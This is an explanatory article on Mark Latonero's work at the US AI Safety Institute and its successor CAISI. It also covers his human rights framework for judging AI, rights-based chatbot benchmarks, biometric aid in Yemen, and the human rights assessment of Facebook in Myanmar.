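# Mark Latonero and international engagement at the US AI Safety Institute

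## Latonero's career and post at the US AI Safety Institute

Mark Latonero, a researcher on technology and human rights, became head of international engagement at the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in April 2024. The institute was a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. Britain had founded a counterpart, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and several other countries were setting up their own. Latonero's job was to bring the methods of the American institute and its foreign partners closer together. Before joining the government, he had argued for judging AI systems by the rights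 set out in international law, such as privacy and free expression. In June 2025 the Trump administration re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### A testing body without legal powers

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI developers in 2023 to let the government examine their newest models before release. The government then needed people to do the testing. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and soon afterwards Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), he recalls that the tests were to deal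 mainly with national security, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, explained the choice of NIST in a public conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, transcribed in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Kelly wanted research, testing and guidance to inform one another because so much about the models was still unknown, and NIST had a long record of scientific research. It had already produced the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. It also had experience running consortia with industry, and the institute's own consortium had 280 members by July 2024.

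NIST's traditions suited an advisory body. Kelly presented the lack of regulatory power as an advantage, arguing that the technology changed too fast for fixed rules and that existing regulators could already deal with AI in lending or hiring. More fundamentally, Reich points out that Congress never authorised or funded the institute. A US agency needs statutory authority to issue binding rules, and the institute had none of its own. The executive order did impose one duty on developers, to report on models trained with very large amounts of computing power and on their safety tests. Responsibility for this requirement went to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had the legal authority for it.

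The US institute was also short of money. Reich says the Commerce Department paid for the team out of "couch change" in its budget, and that 20 to 25 people attended a staff retreat in the summer of 2024. Stanford lent Reich to the government at no charge. UK AISI had about £50 million a year, according to Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS. Working with other countries was partly a way for the US institute to stretch its resources. Kelly observed that the world spent only a fraction as much on AI safety as on AI development, and she did not want new institutes to repeat each other's work.

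### The April 2024 announcement

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, dated 16 April 2024 in NIST's copy, named five additions to the institute's leadership. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped pioneer the training of language models from human feedback, became head of AI safety. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, Mara Quintero Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, Reich senior advisor, and Latonero head of international engagement. They joined Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, whose appointments had both been announced in February.

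According to the release, Latonero was to lead the institute's collaboration abroad, with the aim of "globally aligned approaches to guidance, testing, and standards development". He was also to expand partnerships with other governments' institutes, multilateral organisations, international standards bodies and scientific offices, working towards "a global scientific network for AI safety". Seven months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco. Reich describes the launch as part of the institute's work to spread safety practices at home and abroad, and credits no individual with it.

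### What "international engagement" meant

In this sense, international engagement means getting technical bodies in different countries to measure AI risks in compatible ways and share what they learn. Allen gave Kelly an example of why this is useful. Suppose the European Union requires a safety score of ten and the United States requires only five. The two can accept different levels of risk and still agree on what the scores mean. If they don't agree on the scale, a company selling in both markets has to run two sets of tests and staff two compliance departments. Kelly said a common understanding of safety was one of the institute's goals.

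None of this requires a treaty, because the institute worked on guidance and standards that organisations mostly adopt by choice, although a legislature may later write a standard into law. Kelly distinguished the institute's work from the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul by who took part. Leaders and ministers had made commitments at the summits, while the institute wanted to "bring the nerds together", meaning the people who run the tests and know how the models work. Asked for a precedent, she mentioned aircraft safety requirements, which other countries had adopted because of American expertise, and added that the institute had only guidance and best practices to offer.

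NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* shows how the government divided the work. Latonero wrote it with Jesse Dunietz, Tabassi and Kamie Roberts. Biden's executive order had required the Commerce Department to write such a plan, and NIST published it in July 2024 after a public draft and two rounds of comments. It proposes lead agencies for each government action. The State Department and Commerce were to work with allies on shared principles for AI standards in diplomatic texts. State, with the National Science Foundation and the government's trade-promotion agency, was to bring standards into bilateral talks on AI, including partnerships formed with US AISI. NIST was to consult companies and civil society groups about priorities, and to join State in developing standards with other governments. The technical work was therefore never fully separate from diplomacy, because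 technical staff often relied on diplomats for access to other governments.

According to the release, Christiano's job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models (the most capable at any given time), focusing on abilities that matter to national security, and to advise others on how to do the same. Latonero's job was to align such methods across countries. The plan makes clear that this depended heavily on the testing work, since an official could not take a test abroad before anyone knew how to run it well. It warns that a standard written before the science is ready may turn out useless or even "technically incoherent", and it sorts topics by readiness. Terminology and some general testing methods were ready for standards. Protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might need more work first, and techniques for explaining a model's decisions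 needed a great deal more.

Reich led engagement with civil society organisations, so that the institute heard from more than companies and officials. Latonero's listed partners were governments, intergovernmental bodies, standards organisations and scientific offices. The two jobs must have overlapped, because standards bodies draw their members from industry, universities and campaign groups as well as from governments.

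The plan is also the only work on NIST's list of Latonero's publications, which has separate entries for the July 2024 and April 2025 editions. One passage is close to his earlier interests. Countries disagree about which social concerns a technical standard should reflect, and the plan suggests looking for common ground in international human rights agreements, among other places, since many of the governments and organisations that write standards have already endorsed them. It cites a State Department guide to using NIST's risk framework together with human rights law. It is unclear whether Latonero wrote the passage, since the plan had three other authors, several agencies contributed to it, and nothing marks the passage as his.

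### The career before the post

Latonero earned a doctorate in communication at the University of Southern California, specialising in the social effects of new technologies, and then held a postdoctoral post at the London School of Economics. He later worked at Data & Society, a New York research institute that published his report on AI and human rights in 2018. The U.S. Department of Commerce's biography omits both Data & Society and a fellowship at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. The fellowship appears in *Mark Latonero*, a profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Readers who knew Latonero only from the Commerce biography would have thought he was a policy official with some United Nations experience, and would have missed much of the research behind his views.

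Latonero spent nearly four years advising the UN human rights office on the risks of technology companies' business models, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *NIST Hires Mark Latonero as Senior Adviser for AI, International Cooperation*, a trade-site report that draws on his LinkedIn profile. He was also a senior consultant to the Executive Office of the UN Secretary-General, where he helped write policy on human rights due diligence for the UN's own use of digital technology. Such due diligence means checking in advance whom a system might harm, and how. During this time he was also senior policy advisor at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops recommendations for responsible AI. From 2020 to the end of 2021 he was an outside adviser to the human rights programme at CSIS.

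Latonero was a research professor at Georgetown University when NIST hired him as senior policy advisor for AI, probably in early 2022. FedScoop's *NIST adds senior policy advisor for artificial intelligence* reports that he was to coordinate with policymakers and standards organisations abroad and advise on the risks of AI, a role that looks similar to his later one at the US AI Safety Institute. At NIST, he worked on the AI Risk Management Framework. He then moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as deputy director of its National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated AI work across federal agencies. He also belonged to an OECD expert group on AI incidents, which are cases in which AI systems cause or nearly cause harm.

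The Commerce release says that at the White House he "helped lead on international AI policy", including the executive order. The order gave the Commerce Department many of the tasks that US AISI then took on, among them the standards plan that Latonero later co-wrote. By April 2024 he had dealt with the institute's field as a critic of technology companies, a UN adviser, and an official at NIST and the White House. His appointment looks more like a return to NIST by someone who had spent about two years on international AI policy in government than a human rights researcher's entry into government.

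### From US AISI to CAISI

The institute owed its existence to an order from President Biden, which left it vulnerable to a change of president. Donald Trump revoked the order after his inauguration in January 2025. Kelly left in February, and Insurance Journal reported that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear. Reich was fairly hopeful in March. He said that, as far as he knew, most of the staff hired under Biden were still there and no company had withdrawn from the voluntary commitments. He also thought a focus on weapons and cyberattacks should appeal to both parties.

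He was largely right about the testing. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. The new body continued to evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with developers. SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

The international brief changed more. NIST lists among CAISI's duties representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and working for "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In 2024 the stated aim was alignment with partners, although Kelly already wanted American leadership and fewer obstacles for American companies. In 2026 CAISI evaluates models, including Chinese ones such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and works on removing barriers to the use of AI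 agents in health care, finance and education, as GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reported in May. Slides from NIST (2026) also list the tasks of tracking competition with China and shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI.

Latonero seems to have stayed after the institute was renamed CAISI. The April 2025 edition of the standards plan (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) still lists him as an author, but it made only minor editorial updates, so it is weak evidence of what he was doing that spring. A photograph from July 2025, when the Network's directors met in Vancouver alongside a machine-learning conference, is better evidence. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it with a caption that names Latonero among the Network's representatives. The caption gives no titles or countries,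 but it has nine names and the department lists nine delegations, one of them American, so he was very probably there for CAISI. That is his last known appearance in the role, and no announcement of his departure or record of a later job has come to light.

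## Human rights as a standard for judging AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Data & Society, Latonero (2018) proposed international human rights as a "North Star" for the people who build AI and those who make rules for it. He published the report more than five years before he joined the institute.

### The argument of the 2018 report

Latonero's argument is short, and most of it is in the executive summary, which a law blog reproduced under the title *AI and Human Rights* (2018). He argues that if AI is to serve the common good, its design and use must at least avoid harming basic human values. He then claims that international human rights already express those values for the whole world. If he is right, developers and governments don't need to invent a new standard for AI and can ask whether a system would violate rights that countries have already recognised.

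The minimum condition rules out a common defense of technology, that it does good on average. Suppose a hospital's software saves lives on average but gives one ethnic group worse care. It fails Latonero's condition, however large the average benefit. Someone who judges policies by their total benefit would want to know how large the benefits and harms were before rejecting the software.

The claim that human rights express shared global values needs more defence. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and later treaties made much of it binding on the states that ratified them. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, argue that this history makes the declaration a steadier reference than the measures of toxicity or politeness that AI developers often use, which reflect the culture of the people who devised them. But governments can sign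 the same text and disagree about what it means. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) claims only a "qualified but significant" validity for human rights across cultures, and Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, call the whole regime incomplete and contested. Latonero probably needs only the qualified claim, since no rival list of values has comparable backing from governments.

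In the summary, he calls human rights a tool for dealing with "an important class of risks and harms", which allows for risks of other kinds.

### Five rights

Latonero chose five rights to show how AI was already affecting people: non-discrimination, equality, political participation, privacy and freedom of expression. Other writers have described cases that show what is at stake in each.

Non-discrimination forbids treating people worse because of a characteristic such as sex or race. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, gives the example of an Amazon recruiting algorithm that was biased against women. Equality is broader and includes equal protection by the law. Raad and colleagues asked four chatbots whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics, and ChatGPT, Grok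 and Gemini all answered yes. The researchers object that heavier patrols lead to more arrests, which seem to confirm the statistics. Residents of those neighbourhoods stay under suspicion even if people elsewhere commit the same offences.

The digital rights group Access Now warned in 2018 that AI can harm political participation by creating and spreading disinformation that undermines fair elections. Its report, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, also describes automated censorship that removes the online groups and pages people use to organise gatherings. Access Now treats this as a threat to freedom of association, but removing the pages also silences the people who wrote them.

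The gravest privacy case is the surveillance of Uyghurs in China's Xinjiang region. Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse discusses it in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, written for the university's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. He describes dense networks of facial recognition cameras, databases of DNA and voice prints, and surveillance software that people must install on their own devices. AI systems turn the data into risk scores that can trigger detention.

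### From legal text to technical test

Latonero recommended that companies talk to local civil society groups, especially where rights are already at risk, and assess how their systems affect rights at every stage from design to use. He said governments should write their duty to protect rights into national AI policies and argue for the same at the UN. He asked academics to study the limits of human rights law, the trade-offs between rights, and the actual effects of AI on people's lives. He also recommended that UN investigators keep publicising abuses, and that UN officials and member governments check whether the organisation's existing procedures for monitoring and redress are adequate for AI.

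Latonero concedes that human rights "were not written as technical specifications", and an engineer might object that nobody can build a product to a specification such as "dignity". Latonero wanted lawyers, social scientists and engineers to translate these rights together. Two research teams attempted part of that translation in 2026.

Raad and colleagues cite Latonero's report among the early arguments for using human rights law as the standard. They wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the declaration. Half asked for a yes or no with a short explanation, and the rest used scenarios, dilemmas and loaded premises to draw out a model's reasoning. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the team put the questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar. Human annotators labelled every answer, and judged 73% of ChatGPT's to be in line with the declaration and 11%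 to be against it. Grok did worst, with 42% against, followed by Gemini with 36%. Fanar had only 10% against, but another 12.5% of its responses were refusals, evasions or filtered text. The models seldom rejected a right openly. They usually argued for efficiency, security or science and reached a conclusion that the annotators considered a violation.

The labels depend on contestable readings of the law. One question was whether the state could detain someone who had made credible public death threats but had committed no violence. Grok and Gemini answered yes, and the annotators marked both as wrong under Article 9. That article forbids *arbitrary* arrest and detention, and a credible death threat is a crime in many countries, so a lawyer could reasonably agree with the chatbots' answer. The same two researchers wrote the questions and judged the answers. The team also built an automated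 judge that reproduces the labels well, scoring 89.8% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The automated judge makes the test easy to repeat on new models, but it also reproduces the disputed readings.

Thais and colleagues tested models' legal reasoning instead of their opinions, using realistic scenarios about the right to water that they wrote with human rights lawyers. A model had to identify the issue, recall the relevant rule, apply it to the facts and propose remedies. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored about 50% to 57% overall. On the questions with fixed answers, the models were worst at the first step in a human rights lawyer's work, spotting that someone had violated an obligation.

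Both projects show that researchers can turn rights into tests, but doing so requires many legal judgements. The tests cover only what a chatbot writes, and a model that answers every question correctly can still be used in an abusive surveillance system. Latonero also wanted rights built into business models and workflows.

### Human rights and company principles

A company can rewrite its AI principles whenever it likes. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles and found growing agreement on eight themes, including privacy and accountability, according to the abstract of *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Social Science Research Council). This agreement has little effect if each company decides for itself what the principles require. Chatham House, a London think tank, quotes Philip Alston, a former UN human rights investigator, as saying, "As long as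 you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours". Human rights treaties, by contrast, have outside interpreters. UN committees publish guidance on what the treaties mean, and courts such as the European Court of Human Rights decide individual cases.

Thais and colleagues also contrast human rights with the usual methods of training AI models, which rely on people's preferences or on general ethical commitments. Even if most people in a country prefer a system that treats a minority badly, the government still has a duty to that minority under human rights law.

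These advantages are greatest when the offender is a state. States that ratify a treaty owe duties to the people under their authority, and in some regions a person can take the state to an international court. Companies are not parties to the treaties. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* points out that governments agreed unanimously at the UN in 2011 that companies have human rights responsibilities too. But the UN Guiding Principles that set out those responsibilities are not binding law. A woman rejected by a biased hiring algorithm will probably have to rely on her own country's discrimination law.

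Legislators can narrow this gap. The EU's AI Act, which Risse calls a "genuinely sophisticated instrument", bans some uses of AI and requires assessments of how some others affect fundamental rights. Without such a law, a company's promise to respect human rights may be no easier to enforce than its promise to be fair, though the human rights promise at least refers to a text that the company did not write.

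### Biometric registration in Yemen

In 2019 Latonero applied his approach to a case in which the rights of hungry people conflicted. In December 2018 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had discovered that food was being systematically diverted through a local partner connected to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, according to Arab News' *WFP, Houthis agree deal that could lift partial aid suspension* (2019). Biometric Update's *Yemen rebels agree to biometric WFP aid distribution system* adds that local officials were manipulating the lists of recipients and falsifying records. The WFP wanted to identify recipients by biometrics, such as fingerprints or iris scans. The Houthis objected that Yemeni law did not allow a UN agency to control the data, according to CGD's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* (2019).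 In June 2019 the WFP suspended part of its aid, which affected about 850,000 people in the capital.

Latonero responded in July with a *New York Times* essay, "Stop Surveillance Humanitarianism", excerpted in KFF's *Aid Organizations Must Weigh Risks Of Using Biometric Data To Distribute Assistance*. He granted that privacy might seem a small matter next to starvation, but warned that a warring faction could later obtain the records and take revenge on people it considered disloyal. He complained that aid organisations had no proper way of weighing such risks against the benefits of digital identity systems, and he wanted people to be able to opt out of these systems without losing their food.

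The WFP had a good answer. Its spokesperson, Hervé Verhoosel, said registration would stop diversion and get food to the families who needed it most, according to UN News' *UN food agency begins ‘last resort’ partial withdrawal of aid*. This is a human rights argument too, because the Universal Declaration includes a right to food as well as a right to privacy. There was some evidence that biometrics could help. Raftree and Steinacker (2019), in *Viewpoint*, cite Uganda, where a biometric re-registration of refugees restored confidence in a relief programme after allegations of fraud. But registration would probably have solved only part of the WFP's problem, because a fingerprint can expose an invented or duplicate recipient but can't stop anyone from emptying a warehouse or taking food from a family after the handover.

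Human rights law has a method for such conflicts. A few rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, allow no exceptions, but privacy does. Lawyers ask whether an interference with privacy serves a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary, and whether its benefits justify the harm. Preventing the theft of food is plainly a legitimate aim, and the dispute is about necessity. Latonero's opt-out matters here because if aid workers can check some recipients in another way, they don't need everyone's fingerprints. But the opt-out works only if there is a second way to verify that recipients exist, since a corrupt official could otherwise enter invented families as people who had refused the scan.

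In August, the WFP and the Houthis agreed that the agency would register nine million people with a smartcard system, but that people in the capital would get food before registration began, according to UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019). The deal eased the immediate pressure on families but did not give them the lasting right to refuse that Latonero had asked for. In 2022, Biometric Update's *Humanitarians are embracing biometrics but what does that mean for target populations* still described the rollout as deadlocked.

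Events elsewhere have supported Latonero's warning about delayed harm. According to Forced Migration Review, the UN refugee agency gave biometric data on Rohingya refugees to Bangladesh, which passed it to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled. The Taliban also gained access to biometric data that foreign donors had left behind.

The case also shows a weakness in the human rights approach. The WFP is not a state and has not signed the human rights treaties, and UN agencies have immunity from national courts. A Yemeni family whose data leaked would have had almost nowhere to seek a remedy. Latonero's 2018 recommendation that the UN examine its own procedures for redress seems to address this problem.

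### An anti-poaching camera

Technology companies often present aid or conservation projects as "AI for good". Latonero criticised the idea in a November 2019 essay, "AI for good is often bad", excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI for good can cause human rights harms without appropriate safeguards*. One such project was TrailGuard AI, a small camera with Intel software that alerts rangers to possible poachers in wildlife reserves. At a demonstration, the system had labelled Latonero a poacher.

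Rangers do need help. In Tanzania's Serengeti National Park, 150 of them look after an area roughly the size of Belgium, according to Smithsonian magazine's *New AI Camera Helps Conservationists Spot Elephant Poachers*. *TrailGuard AI in the News*, a page by RESOLVE, the nonprofit that developed the camera, credits an early version with 30 arrests at an East African reserve in 2018. Intel stressed that the rangers, not the software, decide how to respond.

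One mistaken label at a demonstration is weak evidence of how often the camera errs in the field, but it does show a fault in the design. The camera detects unknown people and vehicles, so a herder or a lost visitor could trigger an alert with the label "poacher", which is an accusation. Rangers who have read that word may approach the person differently. The arrest figure doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out how many innocent people rangers pursued because of the alerts, and it comes from an early version of the device.

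Relabelling the alert "person" would be an easy improvement, but Latonero wanted more. He argued that companies should involve local people in the design, and that an independent human rights assessment should help decide whether a project goes ahead at all. Such an assessment would protect the people who live around a reserve, but elephants have no human rights, so their survival would count only as a public interest to weigh against the rights of the people on camera.

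### Uneven enforcement

Even where human rights law is clear, governments apply it selectively. Risse, writing after President Trump's return to office in January 2025, argues that AI regulation serves human rights only if a government meets three conditions. It must be able to enforce rules on the main developers, have a leading AI industry within its reach, and respect rights even against its own interests. In Risse's view, none of the major powers meets all three. China has the industry and the means of enforcement, but the Communist Party's interests override rights. The United States has the strongest industry but weak, scattered rules. The European Union has the firmest commitment to rights, but the companies it most needs to regulate are mostly American or Chinese, and its AI Act leaves room for troubling uses in policing and migration control.

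Risse is too generous in saying that all three have ratified the body of law he wants them to follow. The United States has never ratified the main treaty on economic and social rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights.

Selective enforcement weakens the argument for preferring human rights to ethics principles, because much of that argument depends on the promise of a remedy. It doesn't make the standard wrong, though. UN bodies could describe the abuses in Xinjiang as possible crimes against humanity whether or not China agreed. Risse's proposals are fairly narrow: compulsory reporting of serious AI failures, bans on exporting AI for mass surveillance and on fully autonomous decisions to kill, and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. Governments could adopt these without first agreeing on all of human rights law, but Risse admits that the prospects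 for cooperation have worsened since January 2025.

### Risks that human rights law handles badly

Latonero acknowledged in 2018 that human rights cannot address "all the present and unforeseen concerns" about AI. His five rights barely cover the biological weapons and cyberattacks that the US AI Safety Institute later concentrated on. These dangers are still human rights matters in one sense, since a deliberate epidemic would violate its victims' right to life. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) goes further and proposes replacing many AI principles with human rights, which it presents as a more complete framework for future dangers.

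The right to life gives a government a reason to prevent a biological attack, but evaluators can't use it to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker or to decide what test result should stop a release. Those questions require experiments and a decision about acceptable risk. Human rights law would be even harder to apply to an AI system that escaped human control, because the system would owe no legal duties and a large enough disaster might leave no court to order a remedy.

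National security tests, by contrast, miss human rights risks. A model that can't help anyone build a bomb can still treat job applicants unfairly or help a government track its critics. An institute that tested only for weapons and hacking would have found nothing wrong with Amazon's recruiting algorithm. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) offers a three-stage method for finding such risks in a model, which an institute could use alongside its security tests.

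## Human rights impact assessments and Facebook in Myanmar

In his 2018 report, Latonero told companies to assess how their systems affect human rights. By 2021 several had tried, including Microsoft, which had assessed its AI work, and Facebook, which had commissioned studies of its effects in Myanmar, Indonesia, Cambodia and Sri Lanka. Latonero then examined whether such studies work. He did this with Aaina Agarwal, a human rights lawyer who advised the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI. In *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, Latonero and Agarwal (2021) used the Myanmar study as their main case and judged it a failure, but they thought the method was worth repairing.

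### How an assessment works

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a study of how an organisation's product or practice affects, or could affect, people's internationally recognised rights. Mining and clothing companies used HRIAs long before technology companies did. The assessments are usually based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN special representative John Ruggie published in 2011. Ruggie's report to the UN Human Rights Council describes a framework with three pillars: states must protect people from abuses by others, companies must respect rights, and victims need access to a remedy. A company that skips the assessment does not break a treaty, because the principles create no new legal obligations.

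The company's share of the work, called due diligence, is to assess its effects on rights, act on the findings, track the results and report on them in public. Ruggie left the method of assessment open. BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit that advises companies, used a common method in *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), the study of Facebook in Myanmar.

The assessors begin with a list of rights, which BSR took from the Universal Declaration, the two main human rights covenants, the core labour conventions and treaties on subjects such as torture, racial discrimination and children. The company can't choose the list, and Latonero and Agarwal point out that this limits the trade-offs it can accept.

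After interviews and research, the assessors rank the harms by severity, based on how many people each could affect, how badly it would hurt them, and whether a remedy could return them to their previous situation. BSR treated threats to security as graver than threats to free expression because deaths from mob violence are irreversible, while Facebook can restore a post it deleted by mistake. It ranked them this way even though threats to free expression could affect every user in the country.

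The assessors then decide how the company is connected to each harm. A company that caused a harm must stop. One that contributed to it must end its own part and use its influence to reduce the rest, and it should help to provide a remedy. A company that is only linked to a harm through its products or business partners has no duty to help with a remedy, but it should still act, to a degree that depends on factors such as its influence and the severity of the abuse.

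Finally, the company has to act on the findings, which means giving named people the responsibility and budget to do so. It should also repeat the assessment as conditions change. BSR wrote that carrying out its recommendations was "far more important than the assessment itself".

### Facebook's arrival in Myanmar

Under military rule, only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The government opened the telecommunications market in 2013, and by 2015 mobile access had reached 56%, according to Latonero and Agarwal. In mid-2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar, roughly as many as the country had internet users. Phones came with the app installed, and some shopkeepers set up customers' accounts. Many people got their news from Facebook, and government departments had Facebook pages but no websites. The company had no office or staff in the country.

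The army still held great power after the transition to civilian government. Its commander-in-chief appointed a quarter of the members of every legislature, and prosecutors used vague laws on defamation and "disturbing" material against journalists. The Rohingya, a Muslim minority living mainly in Rakhine State, fared worst. Successive governments had denied them citizenship and restricted where they could travel, whom they could marry and what work they could do.

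Between 2015 and 2017, local civil society leaders travelled several times to Facebook's headquarters in California. They warned that people were using the platform to stir up violence, and compared it to the radio broadcasts that had incited killings in Rwanda. BSR traced such warnings back to 2012. Latonero interviewed civil society organisations in Myanmar for the paper. The paper concludes that Facebook heard the warnings and "all but ignored" them.

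In 2016 and 2017 the army carried out what the government called clearance operations in Rakhine. Soldiers burned villages, killed and raped, and more than 650,000 Rohingya fled. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that monks, officers and officials had used Facebook to present the Rohingya as a threat to the nation. Latonero and Agarwal write that the mission found genocide. BSR described the finding more cautiously, as serious crimes that warrant criminal investigation and prosecution. BSR's wording is safer because investigators can recommend a prosecution for genocide, but only a court can convict.

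Two dates in the paper are wrong. Latonero and Agarwal say that Facebook commissioned the assessment after the UN finding, but BSR started work in May 2018 and the UN mission published its report in August. They also date an open letter from civil society leaders to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to April 2019, but their own footnote gives 5 April 2018. The footnote must be right, because one of the people BSR interviewed in 2018 complained that Facebook took real action only after the letter attracted attention. BSR therefore began work about a month after the letter, and public criticism from Myanmar seems more likely than the UN report to have prompted the study.

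### The missing algorithm

BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, once for meetings that Facebook managed and once independently, and consulted about 60 people. Facebook paid for the study and commented on a draft, but BSR kept editorial control.

Latonero and Agarwal first criticise BSR for not analysing News Feed, the system that picks and orders the posts each user sees. News Feed favours posts likely to draw comments and likes and keep users on the site. This suits Facebook's advertising business, but it can give sensational falsehoods a larger audience.

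BSR's text supports the criticism. BSR described the feed as "algorithmically ranked", mentioned that Facebook makes misinformation less prominent in it, and recommended research into how hate speech spreads. But it never considered whether the ranking had helped hate speech to spread. In its tables of risks, the danger is nearly always that harmful content "may be posted on the Facebook platform, but not discovered and removed". By that description, Facebook's only possible fault is slow moderation, and it makes no difference how many people the feed showed a post to.

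The gap also shaped BSR's judgment of Facebook's responsibility. BSR concluded that Facebook was only linked to hate speech, because users had written it. But if the ranking enlarged the audience, Facebook's own conduct was part of the harm, and "contributed" would be more accurate. Ruggie leaned toward this view, writing in November 2018 that when a company persistently refuses to make substantial changes, the finding that it contributed becomes "inescapable".

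Latonero and Agarwal overstate when they say that BSR found no contribution by Facebook to any harm. BSR found that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression when it deletes legitimate posts in error. This makes BSR's reasoning look worse, because it treated Facebook's deletions as the company's own acts but didn't ask whether its promotion of posts was too.

Neither side measured the feed's effect in Myanmar. The paper relies on general accounts of how such ranking works. BSR observed that people also spread rumours through Messenger and secret groups, and private messages reach people without News Feed. The ranking may have caused much of the damage or little of it. Facebook had data that could have settled this, and an assessor working for Facebook was in a good position to ask for it.

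### The missing history

Latonero and Agarwal's second criticism is that BSR left out the long persecution of the Rohingya. They believe any HRIA in Myanmar should have started there, because the Guiding Principles put the most severe harms first.

This is also largely correct. BSR named the Rohingya only in passing, once among the minorities denied citizenship and once when it summarised the UN mission's account of hatred on Facebook. They don't appear in its table on non-discrimination, which covers "ethnic minorities" in general, or in its breakdown of the population by ethnic group. BSR did address discrimination by analysing four laws on race and religion, including one that critics feared would be used to hold down Muslim birth rates. It referred readers to reports by the UN, Human Rights Watch and others for the wider history.

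BSR deliberately left the history out of its study. In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, a statement that accompanied publication, BSR said it hadn't wanted to "reproduce what was already known" and had chosen a forward-looking approach. BSR also warned in the study itself that the study was neither a fact-finding mission nor an assessment of human rights in the country as a whole.

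It was reasonable for BSR not to repeat a UN report of more than four hundred pages. But a forecast of who will be attacked next depends on who has been attacked before, and a few pages on the Rohingya would have changed the advice. For instance, BSR could have asked how quickly moderators dealt with posts about the Rohingya compared with other posts. The forward-looking approach also doesn't explain why BSR didn't discuss News Feed, since Facebook was going to keep ranking posts.

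### What an earlier study would have shown

Latonero and Agarwal argue that Facebook should have commissioned a baseline study, a description of the human rights situation before the product arrives. Such a study would have found laws that punished critics, news media under heavy state influence, a public new to the internet, and the official mistreatment of the Rohingya. These conditions were already publicly known, and as early as 2012 the consultancy Deloitte had warned telecommunications investors about civil unrest and unclear regulation in Myanmar. The study could have marked the country as a "hot spot", where Facebook would need to rethink its products and strategy before going ahead.

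They concede that a baseline study can't predict exactly what a technology will do to a society. It's also hard to say when Facebook should have done one. A mining company decides to enter a country and applies for a licence, but Facebook was a website that people in Myanmar could start using as soon as they had phones. The paper refers to when the company "decided to operate" there, but it isn't obvious that Facebook ever made such a decision. The opening of the phone market in 2013 could have prompted a study instead, because the Guiding Principles call for a new assessment when a company's operating environment is about to change.

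A harder problem is that Facebook already had much of this information. Local groups had been telling the company in person for years what was happening. A formal study might have reached more senior people, and it would have made it harder for Facebook to claim it didn't know. But it would have protected the Rohingya only if someone at Facebook had the authority and the will to act on it.

### Five conditions for a useful assessment

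Latonero and Agarwal set five conditions for HRIAs of AI:

1. They follow the UN Guiding Principles, and the company treats them as one part of a due diligence process that reaches all its departments.
2. They start with a baseline study and continue through the life of the product.
3. They examine the technology and the business model as a "sociotechnical system", with attention to the gravest threats to rights.
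4. The assessors combine technical, social and legal expertise, include civil society, and use newer methods such as research on algorithmic discrimination.
5. Governments support them with policy and law, which should cover public bodies as well as companies.

A sociotechnical system's effects come from the technology and its social setting together. A feed that rewards lively comment threads may mostly promote celebrity gossip in one country, but in Myanmar the same feed carried posts by generals and monks to readers who had few independent newspapers to check them against. Seeing the danger required studying both the software and the country. BSR wrote a good deal about digital literacy and the law in Myanmar but almost nothing about the software.

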